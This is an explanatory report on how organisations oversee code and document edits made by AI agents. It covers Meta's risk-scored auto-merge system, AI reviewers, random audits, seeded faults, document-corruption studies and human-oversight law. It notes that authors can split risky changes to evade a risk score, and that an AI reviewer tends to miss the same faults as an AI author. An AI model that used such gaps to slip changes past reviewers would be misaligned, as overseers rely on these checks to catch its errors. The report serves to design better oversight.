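- **Delegate the reading to AI.** Agents review every change and call in a person when they are unsure or the stakes are high. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, makes the case for this.
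- **Review the specification.** People agree on the design and its constraints before an agent writes the code, and automated tests check the result. Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, prefers this approach.
- **Slow down.** Agents submit only as much as people can follow. Storey (2026), who writes about how teams lose their understanding of their own software, argues that even disciplined teams must "consciously throttle or shape their practices".

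A team can combine these. Meta's system, for example, also uses an AI reviewer and limits how many changes some agents may merge in a day.

### Should people stop reviewing routine code?

Some organisations already require human review of every change or rule it out entirely. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes the software company StrongDM, which instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". The paper also cites guidelines from Debian (a version of Linux) and OWASP (a software security organisation) that require human review of every pull request.

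Monperrus argues that agents can now serve every purpose of code review, including finding defects and spreading knowledge, at lower cost. In this view, human review of agents' code gives false assurance, because reviewers approve changes that look right and pass their tests. Human review also costs as much as before but brings less benefit, because agents leave fewer faults to find.

The point about false assurance fits the payment service's retry change, but an AI reviewer would see the same tidy diff and passing tests. Much of the paper's evidence comes from benchmarks in which agents fix reported problems, which is easier than noticing unreported ones. Monperrus would also keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, so a person would probably still review the retry change.

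Houck and Laycock disagreed about human review, first on a conference panel and then in writing. Houck wants AI to take over routine checks so that people can concentrate on questions of judgement. Review also teaches junior engineers and spreads knowledge of the code, and Houck worries that teams will lose these benefits if they automate review away.

In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026) replies that these benefits are real but that teams should get them before the code is finished. Engineers can learn more by programming in pairs or designing together, and automated checks can enforce the architectural rules they agree on. Laycock would keep "review by exception" for changes that cross a security boundary, could do widespread damage, or leave the team unsure.

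Houck and Laycock would presumably both send the retry change to a person. They differ mainly on whether a person needs to read routine changes, and neither offers an experiment comparing the two approaches. The survey by Newman and colleagues at a large multinational software company supports parts of each argument. Of the developers asked, 62% agreed that review now feels less like mentoring and 19% disagreed, so the benefit Houck defends may already be fading. But one interviewee called code review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". More developers agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss designs with them less before submitting code, which is the opposite of what Laycock recommends.

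Reviewing the specification could prevent the double charge if somebody at the design session said that no customer may pay twice and asked for a test. It would help less with assumptions the agent makes later, while writing the code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* also asks how thorough testing must be to replace review, and how a team would know that new tests exercise the behaviour they are meant to check.

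Slowing agents down until the ten reviewers in the earlier example could read everything would cut the code submitted by 75%, and most of the lost code would probably have been harmless. In a talk reported by InfoQ (2026), Shevchenko compared rigorous review to a muscle, which people can train but only up to a limit.

Teams can reduce the review load with less effort by returning changes that aren't ready. When Newman and colleagues asked developers which two remedies had helped most, 27% chose having authors review their own changes before submitting them, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. Only 11% chose blocking changes above a certain size.

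### How Meta decides

According to Adams and colleagues, Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), first identifies where a change came from and applies fixed rules. It sends some changes to human review, such as those that touch open-source code or code subject to financial-reporting law.

A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in the live service. It ranks the change against others, and only the safest can continue without human review. How safe a change has to be depends on its source:

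| Source of the change | Share that can pass the risk score |
|---|---|
| A person | Safest 5% |
| An agent or bot without special approval | Safest 20% |
| An approved type of task for Meta's coding agent | Safest 50% |
| A fixed transformation that uses no language model | No score needed once people have approved the transformation |

Each part of the company can adjust these defaults. A type of agent task, such as removing unused code, can qualify only if it has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely rejected or undone its changes. Daily limits stop one type of task from flooding the system.

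Next, an AI reviewer reads the code and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe. Any sign of a bug, security weakness or major restructuring sends the change to a person. Approved changes from bots merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. For changes by people, the system first decides whether the author can merge immediately and have a colleague review the code afterwards. A stricter check then determines whether that later review is needed.

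Meta's RADAR system reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The merged changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. These results show that Meta can merge many changes this way with few incidents, but not that RADAR reviews code as well as people do, because the system selects the safest changes.

Selection alone could produce a large gap in incident rates. Adams and colleagues give an example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would include the remaining 40% of those that cause incidents, so a flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, even if nobody reviewed either. Meta could have measured the effect of human review by randomly assigning some eligible changes to people and others to RADAR,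 but it did not.

The speed figures have a similar problem, since simple changes probably close faster anyway. The paper reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Houck interprets this as 3.3 times faster, or about a 70% reduction.

The retry change would go to a person if Meta's rules listed payment files as off limits. Without such a rule, the outcome would depend on the risk score and on whether the AI reviewer questioned the assumption about the bank.

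### Predicting which changes will take the most work

Other models predict how much work a change will make for reviewers. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 33,707 agent pull requests from 2,807 repositories to identify the 20% of pull requests that attract the most reviews and comments. It uses only information available when the agent opens the pull request, such as the number of lines and files changed, the file types, the length of the description and whether it includes a plan.

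They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.96 on pull requests from a later period and 0.83 on repositories it had not seen. Size alone scored 0.93 and 0.65, so the other features mattered most in unfamiliar repositories. A model that used only the text of the description scored 0.52 on unfamiliar repositories, barely better than guessing.

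If maintainers looked only at the 20% of pull requests the model ranked highest, they would see 69% of the high-effort ones. The model tended to miss small, safe-looking changes that stalled because the agent couldn't deal with a reviewer's feedback.

*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) had less success predicting effort. Its models predicted the number of comments and the time to merge only modestly well, perhaps because these depend on who is available and how a team works. Predicting an exact number is also harder than picking out the top fifth. The models predicted acceptance much better, with F1 scores above 0.95, but F1 can be high simply because most pull requests are accepted. If projects accepted 80% of them, a model that always predicted acceptance would score 0.89.

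Both kinds of prediction estimate how reviewers will react to a change, not how dangerous it is. If a reviewer approves the retry change without comment, the change enters the training data as accepted and low-effort, and the model learns that similar changes need little attention. Meta's score avoids part of this problem because it predicts incidents. Pansuriya and colleagues recommend using their models only to advise maintainers.

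Reviewers' ways of judging risk have also become less reliable. One developer told Newman and colleagues that reviewers used to go easier on coworkers who usually wrote working code, but now have to scrutinize every change "as if an intern has written the code".

### What a good ranking is worth

The share of all faults that reviewers catch is:

share caught = share of faults in the changes they read × share of those faults they notice

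Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes a week, of which 20 contain a serious fault. Reviewers have time to read 100 changes and notice 60% of the faults in what they read. If they choose at random, they will on average read two faulty changes and catch 1.2 of the faults, or 6% of the total. If a ranking puts 70% of the faulty changes among the 100 they read, they will read 14 and catch 8.4 on average, or 42%.

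With the ranking, reviewers catch seven times as many faults in the same reading time. Reviewers who were assigned changes at random would catch only 10% of the faults, even if they noticed every fault in the changes they read. But 58% of the faults still get through with the ranking. Reviewers miss 5.6 in the changes they read, and another 6 are in changes that nobody reads.

A ranking should also account for how much harm a fault could do. Suppose the retry change has a 1% chance of causing $500,000 in refunds and lost business, and a change to a settings page has a 10% chance of causing $2,000 in damage. The expected losses are $5,000 and $200. If both take 40 minutes to read, the reviewer should start with the retry change, even though the settings change is ten times as likely to have a fault.

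### Why some choices should stay random

A team that reads only high-ranked changes can't tell when its ranking stops working. Suppose agents begin to make a new kind of mistake in small changes, and the share of faulty changes that rank in the top tenth falls from 70% to 40%. Reviewers will catch 4.8 faulty changes a week instead of 8.4. The team might conclude that the agents' code has improved, although as many faulty changes are arriving as before.

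Random checks of low-ranked changes can reveal the difference, but slowly. If reviewers spend 10 of their 100 weekly readings on these checks, they will find about two faults in a 50-week year if the ranking works and four if it fails in this way. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. With 25 random checks a week, they would find about five faults if the ranking works and ten if it fails, but they would read fewer high-ranked changes. A team could start with a larger sample when it introduces a ranking or a new agent and reduce it once the results look stable.

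Random checks also give the ranking model better data to learn from. Without them, people will find most faults among the changes the model ranks as risky, and the next version may learn that the others are safe simply because nobody checked them. Production incidents correct some of these mistakes, but a bug that occasionally charges a customer twice could go unnoticed for months. The author of a change can also learn what raises its risk score and split a risky change into several harmless-looking ones, but this doesn't let them evade random selection.

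### What AI reviewers have achieved so far

AI review is already common. Osmani cites GitHub's report that Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews and that agents take part in more than one in five reviews on the site. There is better evidence that AI review speeds up decisions than that it catches more faults.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. They compared three periods in each project: before AI reviewers, after the first language-model reviewer, and after the first agent that could look up other code or run tools. They found three patterns of adoption:

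| Pattern of adoption | Share of projects | Days per 1,000 changed lines before AI | Change in the agent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 46% | 8.5 | 2.5 fewer |
| Early, heavy use of language-model reviewers | 22% | 5.4 | No significant change |
| Little use until agents arrived, then rapid | 32% | 10.4 | 4.5 fewer |

The measure divides time by lines changed, so it can improve just because changes get larger, and reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes. But in the first and third groups, reviews that an agent started or that several agents joined were also less likely to take more than two days, so at least some of the gain appears real.

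Agents did most of the inspection in these reviews, and a person often added just one short comment. In one example, an agent summarised a bug fix and a person replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project then merged the change, but this quick decision doesn't show that anyone confirmed the fix.

Zhong and colleagues found no matching improvement in quality, but they measured warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes or missing descriptions, rather than defects. Most of the increase in warning signs came from "review buddies", which applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. Any project that has one AI tool review everything will trigger this sign. It may be a reason to worry about narrow feedback, but it isn't evidence that more defects got through.

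The same team looked more closely at what reviewers wrote. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 projects, up to November 2025. Some reviewers proposed replacement code, which authors could adopt:

| | People's suggestions | AI agents' suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 25,673 | 88,011 |
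| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Adopted, approximately | 14,500 | 14,600 |
| Not adopted, approximately | 11,200 | 73,400 |

Agents therefore contributed about as many adopted suggestions as people did, but gave developers more than six times as many that they didn't adopt. Google would switch off a tool with so many unhelpful warnings. The comparison slightly understates the agents' usefulness, because an unadopted suggestion may still point to a real problem. In a sample of 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply, 28.7% were wrong, but in 24.0% the developer had made a different fix. Newer agents may also do better.

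More than 95% of the agents' comments proposed improvements or reported defects. People asked more questions. In 31% of their comments on other people's code, they were trying to understand the code or the reasons for it, compared with 17% of their comments on agents' code. "How do we know the bank ignores repeats?" is a question of this kind. A team that replaces people with AI reviewers may therefore lose the comments most likely to expose the double charge.

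Newman and colleagues asked developers whether AI review had helped them. They interviewed 24 people who reviewed a lot of code and surveyed 2,590 others at the same company in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to review code. Among those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster.

But people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of changes than those who didn't, probably because people with long queues are more likely to turn to AI. Among respondents, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient. All these figures are self-reports from one company, and only about 9% of those invited responded.

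### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

In AI research, scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise work they cannot fully check. One possible method is to have one AI review another's work, but this works poorly if both make the same mistakes. Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook the weaknesses it tends to introduce.

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20 out of 100 faults. If their misses are unrelated, only about four faults will get past both. But if an assumption shared by both models makes them miss the same 15 faults, at least those 15 will get past both. The second reviewer then adds little protection, although two approvals look more convincing than one.

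The retry change could easily cause such an error. Many payment systems ignore repeated requests with the same payment number, so several models might assume this bank does too. The risk is greater when the reviewer also reads the author's explanation, which presents the assumption as fact. Human reviewers can make the same mistake, but someone who has worked with this bank may know better.

Of the 928 conversations in Zhong and colleagues' data in which an AI reviewer commented on an agent's code, 94% involved an agent reviewing its own work. These conversations are a small part of the data, and the percentage doesn't show how many faults the agents overlooked. Luo and colleagues' experiment is more suggestive, because evidence from the session log helped GPT-5.6 Sol least when it reviewed code it had written itself.

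Monperrus recommends using several reviewers based on different models and requiring them to agree. Different models may still have learned the same wrong assumption, so a team should also give the reviewers different evidence. One could examine the code before seeing the author's explanation, and another could send a repeated request to the bank's test system, whose reply doesn't depend on the models' assumptions.

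### Records that software can check

Reviewers shouldn't have to read a field if software can decide whether its value is acceptable. Meta's system already requires, for instance, that a change be the latest version and that its tests be in an allowed state. A payment team could enforce these rules:

| Record | Rule for the software |
|---|---|
| Version | Block the merge unless the tested and approved version is the one about to merge |
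| Tests | Block the merge unless all required tests passed after the last edit |
| Approval | Reject approvals from the author's account or from any agent's account |
| Files changed | Send payment code to a reviewer who knows the bank's system |
| Agent and task type | Require human review if this combination caused an incident in the past 60 days |
| Session log | Block the merge if the log is missing or its link doesn't work |
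| Signed statements | Block the merge if a signature is invalid or refers to another version |

A reviewer needs to see the result of a rule check only when a change fails it. The software can then show one message describing what failed and how to fix it. This saves reading time and leaves fewer routine green ticks to reassure the reviewer.

Some of the rules guarantee less than they seem to. Software can confirm that an approval came from a colleague's account, but not that the colleague gave it, and at Manji's company agents were using a person's account. To rely on this check, the team would have to give agents separate accounts and keep them from using people's passwords or keys. Software also can't tell whether the tests that passed cover the right risks.

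A person also needs to read the "Not checked" line in the evidence summary. Software could block the retry change until the line has an entry and a named colleague has answered it, but it couldn't stop a hurried engineer from typing "nothing".

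## What is different when agents edit documents?

A team can block a code change until its tests pass. Contracts and policies usually have no tests because nobody can run them, and software can check little beyond spelling, cross-references and totals. So a reviewer has to read the text to notice that a sentence's meaning has changed or that something is missing.

### What tracked changes show

Suppose the payment company asks an agent to make its customer terms easier to read. One clause says:

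> The Company shall refund any duplicate charge within 10 days of the customer's notice.

The agent rewrites it:

> We will refund any duplicate charge within 10 days of confirming it. Banks usually return such charges within three days.

Tracked changes, the word-processor feature that marks insertions and deletions, would show every edit with its author and time, but edits that look equally minor can have very different effects. Replacing "The Company shall" with "We will" changes only the tone, while replacing "the customer's notice" with "confirming it" changes when the 10-day refund period begins. If a customer reports a double charge on 1 March and the company confirms it on 15 April, the refund is due by 11 March under the old wording and by 25 April under the new.

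Tracked changes also don't record what an edit was based on. The legal department may have asked for the new deadline, or the agent may have thought the two phrases meant the same thing. The new sentence about banks could come from the bank's own guide or have no source. The agent could explain each edit in a comment, but it would have little reason to explain the deadline change if it thought it was only simplifying the language.

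Tracked changes, like code diffs, don't show what the agent failed to add. Suppose the team had told the agent that the company would also pay any overdraft fees caused by a duplicate charge, and the agent left this out. A reviewer who reads every tracked change will still miss the omission.

### How much agents change by accident

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and Python code. Each editing task came with a second task that reversed it, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense and then merging it back in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original document, so any difference in content counted as damage. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowered a model's score, but changing it to 0.2 kg did not.

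After ten of these round trips, the three best models had damaged about 25% of the content on average. Python was the only field in which most models preserved at least 98% of the content, so a team's good experience with an agent's code is weak evidence that the agent will edit a contract well.

About 80% of the damage came from a few round trips that each lowered the score by at least 10 points out of 100. Others went almost perfectly, so several clean edits in a row don't guarantee that the next will be clean. Weaker models mostly dropped content, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. Those errors are probably worse for reviewers, who are more likely to notice a missing paragraph than a wrong figure in a paragraph that looks familiar.

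The models tested were released by March 2026, and newer ones are probably better. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% on this test in 16 months. The models also worked through 20 edits with nobody correcting mistakes along the way. Giving four of them basic tools for editing files did not help.

### Reviewing against what the team agreed

A reviewer can notice that the overdraft fees are missing only if they know about the agreement. Google's Elephant-Goldfish Model, a method for writing software designs with AI, withholds this kind of knowledge from some reviewers. The "elephant" is an agent that works out the design with a person over a long conversation. The "goldfish" is a new session that reads the finished document without seeing that conversation, to test whether the document makes sense on its own.

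Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured what a reviewer misses without seeing the conversation behind a document. An AI model planted nine defects in each of 47 public design documents. For each document, another session wrote a matching conversation of about 2,000 words that stated each missing decision or requirement once. In one conversation, the developer asked for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document set the limit at five minutes. The document also left out a decision to turn off disk writes during tests.

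The reviewer was Anthropic's Opus model, always in a new session. It reviewed each document three times with the conversation and three times without it:

| Planted defect | Found with the conversation | Found from the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| The document leaves out an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The document contradicts a requirement that only the conversation states | 98.3% | 0.2% |
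| The defect is visible in the document itself | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% figure results from the study's design, because Farrag discarded any contradiction that a test reviewer could find from the document alone. The figures for omitted decisions are more informative. Omissions often leave clues. For example, someone reading a document that requires event logging may ask how the tests avoid writing to disk. Even so, the reviewer without the conversation missed 43 of the 141 omitted decisions in all three attempts.

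More reviewing did not make up for the missing information. Google's five-stage review, also without the conversation, took five times as long as a single reviewer but found fewer of the defects (44.9%, compared with the single reviewer's 50.4%).

The conversation helped far more here than session logs helped the AI code reviewers tested by Luo and colleagues. One reason is that these conversations were unusually tidy, with each decision stated plainly and nobody changing their mind. In a separate test on 15 documents with conversations of about 10,000 words, the reviewer still found 92% of the omitted decisions, but those were also stated explicitly. The instructions also told the reviewer which kinds of defect to look for.

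The study had no human participants. AI models planted the defects, wrote the conversations, reviewed the documents and judged the results, so the study doesn't show whether a person would read the conversation or remember a decision long enough to notice it was missing. At 240 words a minute, the shorter conversations take about eight minutes to read and the longer ones more than 40. Farrag suggests that a shorter record of decisions could provide the same information, but did not test one.

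### What doctors missed in AI drafts

Better evidence about people comes from medicine. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors sent 66.6% of these four drafts uncorrected. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor fixed all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

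This looks like automation bias, but no comparison group checked drafts written by people, so haste or ordinary oversight could also explain it. The drafts contained factual errors and harmful omissions. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice what is missing.

The same review also cites a much better result: when people checked notes that software had transcribed from speech, clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who were at the appointment presumably know what the note should say, much as someone who took part in the drafting conversation would know about the overdraft fees. The doctors in the simulation had no such memory to check the drafts against.

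Checking a draft properly can also take up the time the draft was supposed to save. According to the website C4TBH, Dartmouth researchers found that editing AI-drafted replies can take doctors longer than writing their own. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. These clinicians may therefore be more careful with their own patients than the doctors in the simulation were.

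### How Wikipedia's patrollers choose what to read

For about two decades, Wikipedia has dealt with more edits than people can check. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) reports that the English edition receives about 142,000 edits a day, all of which go live without prior review. Checking one day's edits at 30 seconds each would take volunteers almost 1,200 hours.

Volunteer patrollers therefore use software to decide where to look first. A service called ORES estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. Its models were trained partly on edits that volunteers had labelled. They use the text of the edit and, as *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) explains, facts about the editor, such as whether the account is new. A filter then puts coloured marks next to edits whose scores pass certain thresholds. The "maybe damaging" mark catches most bad edits but also many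 good ones, while the "very likely damaging" mark is right more often but misses more bad edits.

TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied these marks on 23 language editions. They compared edits that scored just below a threshold with edits that scored just above it. The two groups should be almost equally good, so a sudden jump in reverts (edits that somebody undoes) is probably an effect of the mark. They estimated these rates for English Wikipedia:

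| Mark | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 6% | 17% |
| Likely damaging | 25% | 47% |
| Very likely damaging | 73% | 80% |

At the lowest threshold, the mark roughly tripled the chance of a revert. Either patrollers were overlooking many unmarked bad edits, or the mark led them to undo good ones. There is some evidence against the second explanation. Among edits by people without accounts, the share of reverts that a third editor later reversed fell slightly at the two higher thresholds, for example from 3.08% to 2.81% for "likely damaging". The study could not show how the filters affected the total number of reverts and did not measure how much time they saved.

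The effect on fairness was mixed. Patrollers have long treated the lack of an account as a warning sign, and the marks made them rely on it less. At the lowest threshold, the revert rate rose from 13.5% to 19.2% for editors without accounts and from 4.6% to 14.3% for editors with them. Editors without accounts had been about three times as likely to be reverted as editors with accounts, and with the marks they were about a third more likely.

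But the marks widened the gap between registered editors with and without a profile page. Those without one are often new. The lowest mark raised their rate from 5.6% to 18.1%, while the rate for editors with a profile page rose from 4% to 7.4%. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also found that ORES itself was biased against editors without accounts and those without profile pages.

Efficient patrolling may also have driven away some of Wikipedia's future volunteers. Halfaker and Geiger describe how the community responded to rapid growth between 2005 and 2007 with prediction models and standard warning messages. These removed damage quickly but made newcomers' first contact with Wikipedia impersonal, and the number of editors fell steadily. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020) recommends that newcomers at least be able to tell when an algorithm has undone their work. A company that ranks document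 edits by risk could discourage junior staff in the same way, particularly if the score depends on who made the edit.

AI-written text creates a different problem because it rarely looks like vandalism. In March 2026, Wikipedia barred language-model text from its articles, except for help with translation and with copyediting one's own writing, according to the Ukrainian news report *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (InternetUA, 2026). Volunteers who suspect a breach now check whether the cited sources support the claims. The Chinese-language news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes an AI-written passage about a beetle that cited real German and French sources, but both were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

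A filter can only help a patroller find the passage to check. *CST* (2026), a paper on moderating web discussions, observes that moderators can use a risk score to decide where to look, but not what to read or how to check it. For the beetle article, the patroller needed the passage from each source that was supposed to support the claim.

### What a document record needs

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, an editing tool built at Salesforce that helps writers check such claims one at a time. A language model suggests edits and labels whether each one adds new information. If an edit does, the tool warns the writer and offers web searches for checking the information. An audit view later highlights all the AI-written text that remains in the document. The researchers labelled 200 edits by hand, and their labels matched the model's on 97.5% of them.

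In a test of the warnings and searches, 35 people adapted travel sales emails with an AI that was set up to suggest wrong facts about half the time. They rejected 23.4% of the wrong suggestions without the warnings and searches, and 43.5% with them. When a participant also audited the finished email, editing and auditing together caught 73%. A check took 44 seconds on average. Participants seem to have done the task without warnings first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

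Contracts are harder. A web search can often settle a fact about a holiday destination, but not whether the legal department approved a refund deadline. An edit that removes a condition also adds no new information, so this kind of warning would miss it. The record for the refund clause would therefore need more than InkSync's label:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Changes of meaning | The 10 days now start when the company confirms the duplicate charge, not when the customer reports it. Nobody requested this. |
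| Sources for factual claims | "Banks usually return such charges within three days": the agent cites page 6 of the bank's guide, which covers only cancelled card payments. |
| Decisions left out | The team agreed to pay overdraft fees caused by duplicate charges. The terms don't mention them. |
| Changes of style | 41 edits, such as "The Company shall" to "We will". |

A reviewer could read the first three entries closely and spot-check the last. The source entry has to quote or describe the relevant passage, since a bare citation would have looked fine in the beetle article too. Software could look for decisions that the agent left out by listing the decisions in the drafting conversation and checking the document for each one. Someone who took part in the conversation would still need to confirm the list, because people change their minds while drafting.

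The weak point is deciding which edits change the meaning. An agent that misclassified its change to the deadline as a simplification would file it under style, where the reviewer is least likely to see it. A second model may not judge edits reliably either. In the round-trip experiment by Laban and colleagues, general similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in damage that the specialised scores measured.

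Fixed rules could flag every edit to a number, a date, or a word such as "not", "may" or "unless" as a change of meaning. They would miss the change to the deadline, because neither "notice" nor "confirming" is an obvious warning word. The company could catch it by keeping the example of the customer who reports a double charge on 1 March and, after each edit, working out the refund date under the old and new wording. In this case, the date would move from 11 March to 25 April. A small collection of such examples is probably the closest a contract can get to a test suite, although, as with code, it covers only the situations somebody thought to include.

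## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers still catch errors?

An approval records who accepted a change, so the company can use it to assign blame after a failure. If the payment service's retry change charges customers twice, the approval will identify the reviewer who accepted it. That reviewer had a tidy diff, 44 passing tests and a description that left out the agent's assumption about the bank. The approval doesn't show how little chance they had of catching the fault, or who decided how many changes they had to review that day.

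### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming them protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Early headlines blamed human error, but managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. The operators did make mistakes, but they were working from wrong information, as the payment reviewer would be.

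Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. By the time newspapers reported overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, months of inquiries had traced them to the manufacturer's software. A session log could similarly protect the payment reviewer by showing where the assumption came from.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, such as the risk scores that judges consult before sentencing. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. They follow wrong advice, override good advice, and often trust an algorithm more when it comes with an explanation, even when the algorithm is wrong. Green concludes that the policies create a false sense of security and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the system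 to frontline staff. For example, after Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Code reviewers have some advantages over the officials in Green's evidence. A reviewer can run the code or ask somebody who knows the bank, while a judge can't test whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green would require agencies to show that their planned form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and doesn't propose leaving decisions to algorithms alone.

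*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) responds to such criticism by setting out when oversight can work. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The payment reviewer would need the authority to refuse the change, a record that shows the assumption, and enough knowledge of the bank to see why that assumption matters. They would also need time to follow it up, and they would need to want to find faults rather than clear a queue.

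Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with power, knowledge and self-control is also morally responsible for the result. This fits Jarmak's advice to assign responsibility only where there is control. But the account by Sterz and colleagues is philosophical, and the experiments it cites have mixed results. A company could believe it had met every condition while its reviewers still missed most faults, so it has to measure how many they catch.

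### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The article sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch.

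The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Euronews (2025) lists analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples of high-risk uses. Code review in general is not one of them. If the payment company also sold software that scored loan applicants, Article 14 would concern oversight of the scores, not review of each code change.

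### Why approval rates mislead

A company can easily count how many changes its reviewers approve, and a rate near 100% looks like rubber-stamping. But the rate reveals very little about whether reviewers catch faults. Suppose three reviewers each receive 1,000 changes, of which 10 are faulty:

| Reviewer | Faulty changes rejected | Sound changes rejected | All changes approved | Faulty changes approved | Sensitivity (d′) |
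|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 60% | 10% | 89.5% | 4 | 1.5 |
| Inattentive | 15% | 10% | 89.95% | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| Suspicious | 84% | 30% | 69.5% | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The inattentive reviewer lets through more than twice as many faulty changes as the attentive one, but their approval rates differ by less than half a percentage point because 99% of all changes are sound. A company would need about 71,000 reviews from each reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

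The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is:

d′ = z(share of faulty changes rejected) − z(share of sound changes rejected)

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. The attentive reviewer scores 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. The inattentive one scores −1.04 + 1.28, or about 0.2, close to the 0 that someone rejecting changes at random would score.

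The suspicious reviewer is no better than the attentive one at telling faulty changes from sound ones, but demands less evidence before rejecting a change. As a result, the suspicious reviewer rejects 2.4 more faulty changes and 198 more sound ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that common measures, such as accuracy and how often people agree with an AI, can hide this kind of shift. A company therefore needs to know the rejection rates for both faulty and sound changes. It can't calculate either from its approval records, because they don't show which changes were faulty.

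### Planting known faults

An organisation can place known errors, called seeded faults, among the changes under review to see whether reviewers catch them. Giving each reviewer about 20 seeded faults would usually make it easy to tell attentive reviewers from inattentive ones.

Airports have done something similar for years, using X-ray systems that project images of bombs, guns and knives onto pictures of real bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the object was a projection. If it was, the screener has to check the bag again without it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system had added a threat image to 2.9% of the bags.

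Screeners who found more projected items also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security. However, the projected items were easier to find, so a screener who spots 90% of them will probably spot less than 90% of real threats. The system also couldn't measure false alarms, because it counted every bag that screeners rejected, including many that broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. A software team would have the same difficulty, because reviewers often return correct changes for reasons such as style. The team could ask a second person to judge a sample of the returned changes.

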